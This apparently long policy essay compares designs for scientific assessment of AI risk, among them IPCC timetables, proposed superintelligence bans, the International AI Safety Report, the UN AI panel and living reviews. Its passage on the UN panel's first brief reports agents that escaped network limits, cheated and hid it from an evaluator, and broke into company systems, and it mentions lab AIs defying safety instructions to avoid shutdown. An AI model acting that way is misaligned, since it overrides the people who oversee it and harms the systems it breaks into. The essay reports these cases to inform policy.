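Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session without a decision, and it resumed online from 1 to 3 December. By then the budget had become part of the dispute, because some countries objected to spending plans they thought favoured a particular timetable. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without a 2027 budget the IPCC's secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had on running costs or authors' meetings. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported in November that scientists working on the reports had warned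 about both money and timelines in an open letter. Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief. They put off the timetable until their next in-person meeting.

The scientific work has continued throughout, with governments approving the authors' activities one year at a time. Skea told Carbon Brief in April 2026 that the dispute had not yet delayed the science, but warned that the rival timetables would start to diverge in 2027. Authors still do not know for certain when their evidence cut-off will be, as Belgium complained in Lima. This would be a serious defect in a panel on AI, because researchers would not know the deadline for testing a new model, and each month of delay after the cut-off would make the evidence older.

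### Who takes part

Before the December session, more than 30 African countries wrote to the secretariat about the difficulties of meeting online, including unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten of Africa's 54 countries had been able to take part. Kenya had warned in Bangkok that online briefings would entrench inequity, and the December session confirmed this. Yet the IPCC may have to meet online more often, because its secretariat projected in March that the money would run out by the end of 2028.

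Meetings in person also leave many countries out, so an IPCC consensus is among the governments that are able to come and stay. Delegates from 89 of the 195 member countries attended the Lima session, and Skea told AFP that 60 or 70 members are absent from any given meeting. When sessions run late, small delegations have to leave before the end, as Nepal has repeatedly complained. In Bangkok, governments added the timetable to the agenda on the first day, and several delegations objected that many small island states were absent and had not known it would come up.

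Poorer countries also disagree about whether extra time would help them. South Africa, Burundi and Zimbabwe asked for more. São Tomé and Príncipe said that a longer cycle would further strain its government, and The Gambia expected delay to weaken climate finance for developing countries. South Korea suggested training and more use of material not published in journals, neither of which requires a later publication date. A panel on AI could go further and pay for reviewers in countries that have few. That would probably increase participation more than another year would, although it would not help researchers whose studies are awaiting a journal's decision.

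### Deliberate delay and control of the calendar

Some observers believe the capacity argument is partly a pretext. After the Bangkok session, the French government said it was deeply concerned about "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone the publication schedule". Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia said that the countries opposing the proposed timetables resembled the group that had slowed or blocked UN negotiations on cutting emissions. Lisa Schipper, an AR6 author, called the refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science (Carbon Brief, *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history*, 2025).

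Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate modelling, and that the co-chairs had not engaged enough with their proposals. But she suspected that the governments' complaints about capacity and holidays hid reasons they would not give in public, because small island states and many of the least developed countries have even less capacity and did not make those complaints. De Pryck also saw both obstruction and legitimate points about inclusivity. South Africa made an accusation in the other direction, telling the Lima session that certain delegations were using intimidation to make developing countries change their positions.

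Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is deliberate, but it makes little difference under a consensus rule, because a government that wants to stall can make the same objection, with the same effect, as one that sincerely needs more time. In Lima, a majority of countries, spanning every region and level of development, favoured a 2028 timetable but could not adopt it. The IPCC's rules allow it to record dissent on a report, but this doesn't work for a timetable, because countries have to agree on a single publication date.

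The need for general agreement makes an approved summary hard to disown, but it also lets a handful of members decide when a summary is approved. Under a conditional ban, a government that wanted the ban to last could hold up certification without arguing about safety. The founders of a panel on AI could reduce this risk by requiring consensus on the text but not on the dates. They could write the dates into the panel's founding rules or let its scientific leaders set them, as the Cook Islands and others wanted the IPCC's co-chairs to do.

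Governments might not choose a fast calendar, however. Saudi Arabia has asked for fixed timelines for IPCC cycles, and India wants every cycle to last seven years. A government that lost the argument over dates could also retaliate by holding up the text at the approval session. India said in Bangkok that the IPCC had not seriously considered developing countries' concerns during AR6, and that this had made the approvals difficult. A fixed calendar would therefore need a rule for when governments have not agreed on the text by the deadline. The panel could publish anyway and record who dissented, but each dissenting government could then disown the certificate.

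## The case that slowness does little harm while development is banned

A slow panel would certify obsolete systems only if developers kept replacing them while the panel worked. Under the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, a late report would merely prolong the ban, which does little harm if the ban is justified.

Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, explained that he had signed the Statement because he read it as a simple rule that nobody may build anything that might plausibly be a superintelligence until they make a strong case for doing so. Under that rule, development would stay banned until someone made that case, whether the panel took 30 months or 89.

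If a ban held back the most capable systems, the evidence would also go out of date more slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, proposes a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. If the halt worked, the best systems at the end of a review would be much like those at the start, so the panel's test results would still apply. This is an inference from the proposal, which does not cover how scientists would review the evidence.

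A wrong approval would do more harm than a late one. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and consider even that risk unacceptable. Governments can end a halt early if it turns out to be longer than necessary, but they could not undo the creation of a superintelligence that escaped human control. The halt might last decades, in which case the extra time needed for a full assessment rather than a special report would hardly matter.

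### Two designs for a ban

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Developers who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to hand over their code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. To enforce these limits, the coalition would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

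US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold that included systems that only match humans across a broad range of tasks.

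| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Training above 10^24 operations; further training of existing models above 10^23; research towards more capable general AI | Superintelligence; any system with a listed "precursor" trait |
| Pauses | Nothing separately | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| Still permits | Use of existing models; small training runs; larger ones with approval; exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | AI below the threshold that has no precursor trait; after the pause, advanced AI from companies with a federal charter |
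| Scientific advice | Coalition Technical Body, which also runs inspections | Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board |
| Final decision | United States and China, each with a veto | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Only the treaty design has a condition similar to the Statement's. In it, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. They leave the exact conditions open.

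The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so lifting the ban would require Congress to change the law, whatever scientists found. Its pause on other advanced AI would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The advisory board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the end of the pause would not depend on the board's conclusions about superintelligence.

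### Whether the frontier would stand still

Limits on computation do not stop capabilities from growing if algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued during a 30-month review, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations at the end would match one that needed about 1.6 × 10^25 at the start, which is above the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. Over an 89-month cycle, the computation needed would fall about 3,500-fold. The size of computer that inspectors had to monitor would shrink at the same rate. Within three years, they would have to monitor computers less powerful than a single H100 to get the protection that the 16-chip rule gave at first.

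Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think governments could verify the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few people might be enough to make a large advance. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

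Permitted systems would still improve during the ban. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, and its definition of restricted methods excludes techniques that do not change a trained model, such as better prompting. Companies could also build better software around old models. The paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that OpenAI's reasoning models, which gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, were an early sign that limits on training might matter less.

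Scher and colleagues also wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research, because AI that can do this could find better algorithms while running on permitted hardware. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive than controlling how they train new ones. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI used in research accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A halt that began now would therefore be harder to enforce than the one Scher and colleagues planned.

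The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill are meant to deal with this. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models, since the bill's sponsors say that today's AI can automate such research. If Schlangen is right, a panel could draw on tests of systems more capable than any still in legal use, and its evidence would no longer lag behind the technology.

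That advantage would last only until someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The Sanders-Casar bill would bind only the United States, although it directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. A 30-month review under an American ban could therefore end two years after the frontier had moved abroad. Governments inside a treaty might also run secret projects, which a panel relying on published studies would not detect.

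Evidence would go out of date much more slowly under a ban that covered every capable country and restricted research as well as training. A ban in only one country would do little to help a panel that had to judge the world's most capable systems.

### Experiments that a ban would prevent

Existing evidence can also stay current because nobody is producing new evidence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told supporters of the Statement that the "until proven safe" condition worried him more than a permanent ban. He did not understand how existing research could proceed under that condition. Mowshowitz replied that the Statement did not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI, and that no reasonable version of the ban would affect development much for the next few years.

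The Sanders-Casar bill could restrict research much more than the draft treaty would. Under the treaty, the Coalition Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations, even ones that needed training above the strict limit, unless the United States or China objected. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans among the bill's precursor traits, and Reason points out that the bill forbids possessing or funding systems with these traits as well as deploying them. Read literally, the bill would stop a laboratory from keeping a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception.

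Exemptions would not solve the whole problem. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, no responsible panel could ask for a test on such a system, and its members would have to extrapolate from weaker systems and theory. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might agree that a method had worked on every system they were allowed to test and still disagree about whether it would work on a superintelligence.

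Some AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research. A ban on more capable models would deny them the systems that might help most. Scher and colleagues don't see this as a great loss because they consider the plan an irresponsible gamble. In their view, the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be controllable. If they are wrong, the ban would slow alignment research and so delay the consensus needed to lift it.

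### Who gains from delay

Anyone who wants a conditional ban to last only needs to prevent agreement. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either country could keep the limits in place by rejecting any proposed change, without giving a scientific reason, much as a handful of governments have left the IPCC's seventh assessment without a timetable. The country that was behind in AI would have the clearest motive, since the ban would stop its rival from pulling further ahead. Scientists who opposed superintelligence even if it were safe could also block certification if the threshold for a "broad" consensus were high enough.

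Developers would gain from delay whenever the ban needed tightening. As algorithms improved, the coalition would have to lower its training limits to keep capabilities where they were. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could lower them at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If they deadlocked, the old limit would stand while models trained under it became more capable. Slow scientific advice would do harm here, because the governments would need evidence within those thirty days.

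Politicians would control how long the Sanders-Casar pause lasted. Senators could prolong it by holding up appointments to the new department, and an administration could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and writing lenient rules.

No ban exists now, so developers can build whatever they like while a panel deliberates, and a longer review benefits them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has since said that a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. The argument that a slow review does little harm will not apply until some such law passes.

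### What waiting would cost

People who want to go faster think a long ban would give up enormous benefits. The Statement's own preamble accepts that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and Casar is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. For Trump the loss would be strategic, because he wants the United States to keep its lead over China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, using the word for AI in general. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would accept these losses because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous.

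Another year of review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a wrong approval enough to outweigh the benefits it delays. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowered the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lose more lives than it saved only if superintelligence would have prevented more than about 13% of those deaths. This estimate leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for waiting, and benefits other than longer lives, which would weaken it.

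The case for an extra year of delay is weaker if nobody learns anything during it. A year spent arguing about a timetable forgoes the same benefits as a year of experiments but reduces the risk of a mistake much less.

Waiting also becomes more dangerous if the ban starts to fail. Scher and colleagues foresee that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Those leaders would want scientific advice within weeks, and a panel halfway through a multi-year cycle would have no report to give them.

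## The case for a regular report with interim updates

A panel would publish a full report on the whole subject at fixed intervals, typically every year, and issue interim updates between editions on the parts that had changed most. It could advise governments within weeks because it would rely on the last full report for everything an update didn't cover.

### The IPCC's 1992 supplement

The IPCC tried this early in its history. It finished its first assessment in August 1990, and governments then began negotiating a climate convention, which they planned to sign in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The next full assessment was years away. To give the negotiators newer evidence, the IPCC agreed in March 1991 on six tasks for a supplement: national greenhouse gas emissions, regional climate predictions, energy and industry, forestry, vulnerability to sea-level rise, and scenarios of future emissions.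 Delegates to Working Group I agreed on the text of its part in January 1992, and the full Panel met the following month to complete the supplement. The supplement took about 11 months, compared with 30 for the special report on 1.5°C.

The physical scientists saw no reason in the research since 1990 to change the main conclusions of the first assessment, but they did revise some important details. They now thought that sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels might have offset a significant part of the greenhouse warming in the Northern Hemisphere. They also found that CFCs, a group of industrial gases, had a cooling effect by destroying ozone, which cancelled much of the CFCs' own warming.

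Governments approved this update, so a panel can work quickly without bypassing them. But the update was easy to approve because it left the main conclusions unchanged and governments wanted it for a negotiation already under way. They would probably take longer to agree on an update that withdrew a finding that superintelligence was safe.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government, supported by 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the scientific evidence about the risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, note that Britain alone set the procedures and gave the chair full editorial control. The initial mandate was one year, but the series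 has continued.

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| First edition | January 2025 | The same subjects, in full |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New evidence on capabilities and risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | February 2026 | Risks that arise at the frontier of AI |

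Bengio's team had no earlier assessment to build on and no established procedure, yet it published an interim report in six months and a full one in 14. An AI panel that starts from nothing can therefore be much faster than the IPCC, provided it can skip some of the IPCC's steps.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to a wider set of reviewers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some are advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Others are senior researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, or people from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make some of the models under assessment. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the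 text.

The United Nations has since set up a panel that works in a similar way. The table compares the two with the IPCC.

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | United Nations panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Governments agree an outline | Governments gave a broad mandate; the chair and writers decide the content | The General Assembly gave a broad mandate; the panel picks subjects for its briefs |
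| Choosing authors | Scientists elected by governments choose, mostly from official nominations | Independent writing team under the chair | General Assembly appoints 40 experts |
| Outside review | Two full drafts, with governments joining for the second | Specialists, then national advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation after the preliminary report |
| Final word | Governments, line by line | Chair | Panel members, by broad consensus |

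Most of the steps that Bengio's team omits involve governments. The national advisers give only technical feedback, and no plenary approves a summary. An adviser can disagree publicly but cannot hold up publication. In 2024, for example, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative".

The team doesn't wait for journals either. Much of the best AI research never goes through peer review, and the interim report drew on some of it. But Pouget and colleagues point out that the team used only published sources and couldn't use companies' confidential data. The team could therefore work faster than the IPCC and still know less than the developers.

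### What the Key Updates added

An interim update can cover changes that happen after the main report is published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *Second Key Update* that at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, which describes how an AI developer intends to test for and limit the risks of more capable models. They also reported that the number of companies with one had more than doubled during 2025. A government still relying on the January edition would have missed most of that growth.

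The second edition, which appeared about ten weeks later, also gave a figure of 12, this time for companies that had published or updated a framework in 2025. It reported that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. On this point, the update gave governments nearly the same information as the full report, slightly sooner.

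A certifying panel would care more about whether the safeguards worked than about how many companies had a framework. The update was much less conclusive about their effectiveness. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm. Developers had made their models somewhat better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get past its safeguards, but skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Governments learned from the update that companies had become more willing to write safety plans, but they did not learn whether those plans made superintelligence safer.

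The updates were also badly spaced. More than eight months passed between the first edition and the first update, and then both updates and the second edition came out within four months. If the team had published the updates in April and July instead, governments would have had fresher evidence for most of the year, and the updates would have overlapped less with the second edition. A panel could fix its dates in advance, or commit to an update whenever a new model invalidated one of its findings.

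Updates are quicker to produce partly because they cover less. The second update had 13 named writers, fewer than half as many as the full edition. It left societal resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm) for the full edition.

A narrow update can also mislead people about safety, which depends on how capabilities compare with safeguards. Bengio's team updated its evidence on capabilities in October and its evidence on safeguards six weeks later. In between, readers judging whether safeguards were keeping up had to compare new findings on capabilities with January's findings on safeguards. This did little harm in 2025, when nobody was using the report to certify anything. A certifying panel would have to reconsider its overall conclusion in every update, even if only one part of the evidence had changed, so its updates would take longer.

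### The United Nations panel and its first brief

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report and can add thematic briefs. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Two are from the United States and two from China. According to the United Nations, the panel's reports represent a broad consensus, so members do not have to endorse every point.

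The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after three days of in-person meetings and more than 60 online. At the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. It plans to release that report in May, about ten months after the preliminary one.

Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covered these incidents. It came out on 21 September, less than 12 weeks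 after they ended. In July the panel had proposed briefs on other subjects, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance.

An IPCC-style report could not have come out so soon, because governments would first have had to agree on the subject and there had been no time for journal articles about the incident. The panel drew on earlier research, but it could publish quickly because the two companies had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated it. If a developer had kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

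The brief considerably strengthened one of the panel's findings. In July the panel had described AI systems that violated their safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel added that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen.

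Suppose governments had certified superintelligence as safe in July on the grounds that agents misbehaved only in artificial tests. The brief would have given them reason to reconsider by late September. A panel that published only annually would have left the finding in place until 2027.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) responded within about two weeks with *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and too few restraints, and the agents behaved predictably. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. They wanted the panel to put more weight on making companies legally liable.

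The panel addressed these points. It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and it discussed civil liability, though it thought causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish. The dispute is mostly about emphasis, but emphasis would matter for a certificate. Stricter enforcement might make further development safe if careless companies caused the incident, but it would not be enough if current training methods give agents goals of their own.

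A longer review might have brought out this disagreement before publication. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post revised versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. This makes it easy to correct errors and trace the changes. But the first version came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, so the most important readers were likely to see the version that had been checked least.

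### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues anticipated many of these problems in a paper that came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and politically inclusive. Governments are more likely to accept a report's findings if they help write it, but they also slow it down and may weaken it. A broad report interests more countries but gives them more to argue about.

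Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The United Nations would run one modelled on the IPCC, in which scientists and governments would together cover a wide range of subjects over a cycle of several years. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions it addressed but would have little other influence. The United Nations could formally request the annual report as evidence for its own, but neither report's publication would depend on the other's. Pouget and colleagues warned that if the publication dates were tied together, a delay to one report could delay the other.

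The annual report has turned out much as Pouget and colleagues hoped. Bengio's team has kept editorial control and narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the United Nations panel. The panel's preliminary report cites both the second edition and the First Key Update. The main thing the annual report still lacks is a permanent international home. Pouget and colleagues considered a network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council, and found drawbacks in all three. The UK AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat for the second edition, together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

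Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientist-led process at the United Nations, because it might dilute the attention given to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of involving governments. The United Nations did nearly the opposite. It set up a panel of independent scientists that reports every year, and its secretariat says the findings are not subject to United Nations review or approval. Governments discuss the annual report at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance but do not negotiate its wording.

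So far, the panel's broad remit has not crowded out the most serious risks. Its preliminary report covers topics from farming to child safety, but its first brief was about losing control of AI. The worry about legitimacy was better founded, because there are now two quick reports by scientists and no slow one that governments have agreed. A certificate would probably need governments' agreement more than a second quick report.

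The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues wanted some overlap to help the two groups coordinate, but it makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence of scientific consensus than agreement between two separate groups would be.

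Still, the United Nations panel is the closest existing body to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* would require. Its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and it has told governments it is ready for new tasks. Governments could ask it next year how many experts think superintelligence can be built safely. But the resolution limits it to non-military matters, so it would need a new mandate to assess a military project to build superintelligence.

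### Government backing

Thirty countries back the International AI Safety Report, but their backing is much weaker than IPCC approval. A country can nominate an adviser and support the work without agreeing to the findings. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to give even this support to the second edition, unlike the year before, and that Bengio had confirmed this. According to Time, American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version, and it was unclear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international commitments. Bengio and colleagues list China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States.

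The same month, the United States opposed the United Nations panel, and the Associated Press reported that the American delegation had called it an overreach. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two.

Neither refusal caused a delay. The second edition came out in time for its planned presentation at the summit in India, and the United Nations panel met in March. India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which want a slower timetable at the IPCC, nominated advisers to the AI report but had no opportunity to stall it.

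The American refusal would matter a great deal for a certificate, however. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If the United States rejected a finding that superintelligence was unsafe, the panel would have failed to persuade the country with most of the world's capacity to build it.

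Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in United Nations negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. In his view, institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

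As a compromise, governments could approve the full report and let scientists issue the updates alone. This would work well as long as the updates confirmed the report or added detail, as the IPCC's 1992 supplement mostly did. But if an update contradicted a finding that governments had approved, any government that preferred the old finding could object that it had never agreed to the new one, as Saudi Arabia did over the IPCC annex on tipping points.

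Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how they would respond to an update. For example, they might commit to suspending a certificate if the scientists reported that one of its main findings no longer held, and to debating the wording afterwards. They would have to commit before they knew which country's companies the update would affect. The United States seems unlikely to agree, since it declined to sign even a non-binding report.

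## The case for assessments that are revised continuously

Even a panel that issues interim updates works to a calendar, so evidence that arrives just after one update has to wait for the next. A rolling assessment stays open permanently and is revised whenever important evidence arrives. Medical researchers have the most experience with this approach, which they use in living systematic reviews.

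In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question using a method they fixed in advance, and often pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that results used to take between 2.5 and 6.5 years to get into a published review. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews had missed evidence that could change their conclusions. In 2014, *Living Systematic Reviews* proposed replacing the "intense, sporadic effort" of ordinary reviews with moderate, continuous work.

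### How a living review works

Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has maintained a living review of e-cigarettes since 2020. The review assesses whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking and whether they are safe to use for that purpose. According to *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024), the team published a protocol before starting that set out how often it would search for new studies, what would make it revise the review and when it would consider stopping.

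An automated search of the main databases runs at the start of each month. The team screens the results within a week and extracts the data from any new study. If a study would not affect the conclusions, the team lists it for readers. If it could change a finding or how certain the finding is, or if it covers something new such as pregnant smokers, the team begins a full update. It aims to publish the update within three months of the search, as a new version under the same review number.

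The monthly searches continue while the team prepares an update. Butler and colleagues explain that most studies found during this time wait for the next update, but the team holds the current one for a study that would change the main result on quitting or that points to a new serious harm. The team would consider ending the living review once the evidence on every outcome was of high certainty. Another Cochrane team, which studied delayed antibiotic prescriptions, ended its living review in August 2022 because it had reached a reasonable level of certainty.

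The e-cigarette team published three full updates in the first two years, and their main conclusion became much firmer. Before 2020, the evidence on most outcomes had low or very low certainty, partly because the trials had used outdated devices. The latest version, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), reports high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes work better than products such as patches and gum. About nine people in 100 would quit with e-cigarettes, compared with six using the other products.

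The evidence on serious harms is much less certain, because such harms are rare and even 104 studies contain too few cases. A panel on AI might likewise learn fairly soon that a safety method usually works, but take far longer to learn how often it fails badly.

That version was also less current than "living" suggests. The team published it on 10 November 2025, more than eight months after the 1 March cutoff for its searches. Readers who wanted newer evidence had to look at the team's monthly search results. The update added two trials to the comparison with patches and gum, but the January 2025 version of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* had already rated the evidence on quitting as high-certainty.

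### Author fatigue

The workload of a living review can grow quickly when its field does. In March 2020 a Swiss-led team began one on how many people infected with the coronavirus never develop symptoms. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's first search produced 89 records to screen and its February 2021 search produced 4,213. The team published four versions between April and September 2020, but the fifth took another 16 months. The core team of seven was overwhelmed, so it recruited 20 volunteers, who each promised at least three hours a month, and narrowed the review's scope.

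Their answer also became less definite as evidence accumulated. The studies' results varied more with every update, and in the fifth version the team stopped giving a single figure for the proportion of infections without symptoms. A panel on AI would need a protocol that let it withdraw an answer.

Many teams gave up sooner. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) found in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* that by June 2023, teams had never updated 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19. Teams had promised to update six of the reviews every four to six months, but kept to that schedule for only one. The 16 treatment and prevention reviews that were still officially living covered 118 trials and left out another 119 that looked eligible. The teams blamed editorial delays, lost funding, the burden of screening and the return of their normal work.

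Most of the authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed believed their conclusions were still correct, but readers could not check this. If a living review stays the same for a year, governments relying on it as a safety certificate would have to know whether nothing important had happened or nobody had looked. Under the reporting guideline *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, authors should now state when they plan to stop updating. A panel could go further and publish a dated notice after every search, even when it found nothing.

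Keeping a review current does not always take much work. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) recorded author teams in six pilot reviews spending between five minutes and 32 hours a month. Institutions may also be able to keep a review going longer than volunteers can. The Pan American Health Organization, a United Nations health agency, updated its living review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times as it grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. A panel on AI would have to keep many questions open at once, so it would probably need permanent paid staff.

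### Updating the IPCC's numbers between assessments

Since 2023, a group of climate scientists has used methods from AR6 to update some of the IPCC's most important figures every year. The fourth update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 sets of indicators, from greenhouse gas emissions to sea level. The process is quick, although an annual paper is not quite a rolling assessment. Forster and colleagues submitted the paper on 14 April 2026 and published it on 11 June, after peer review but without seeking government approval.

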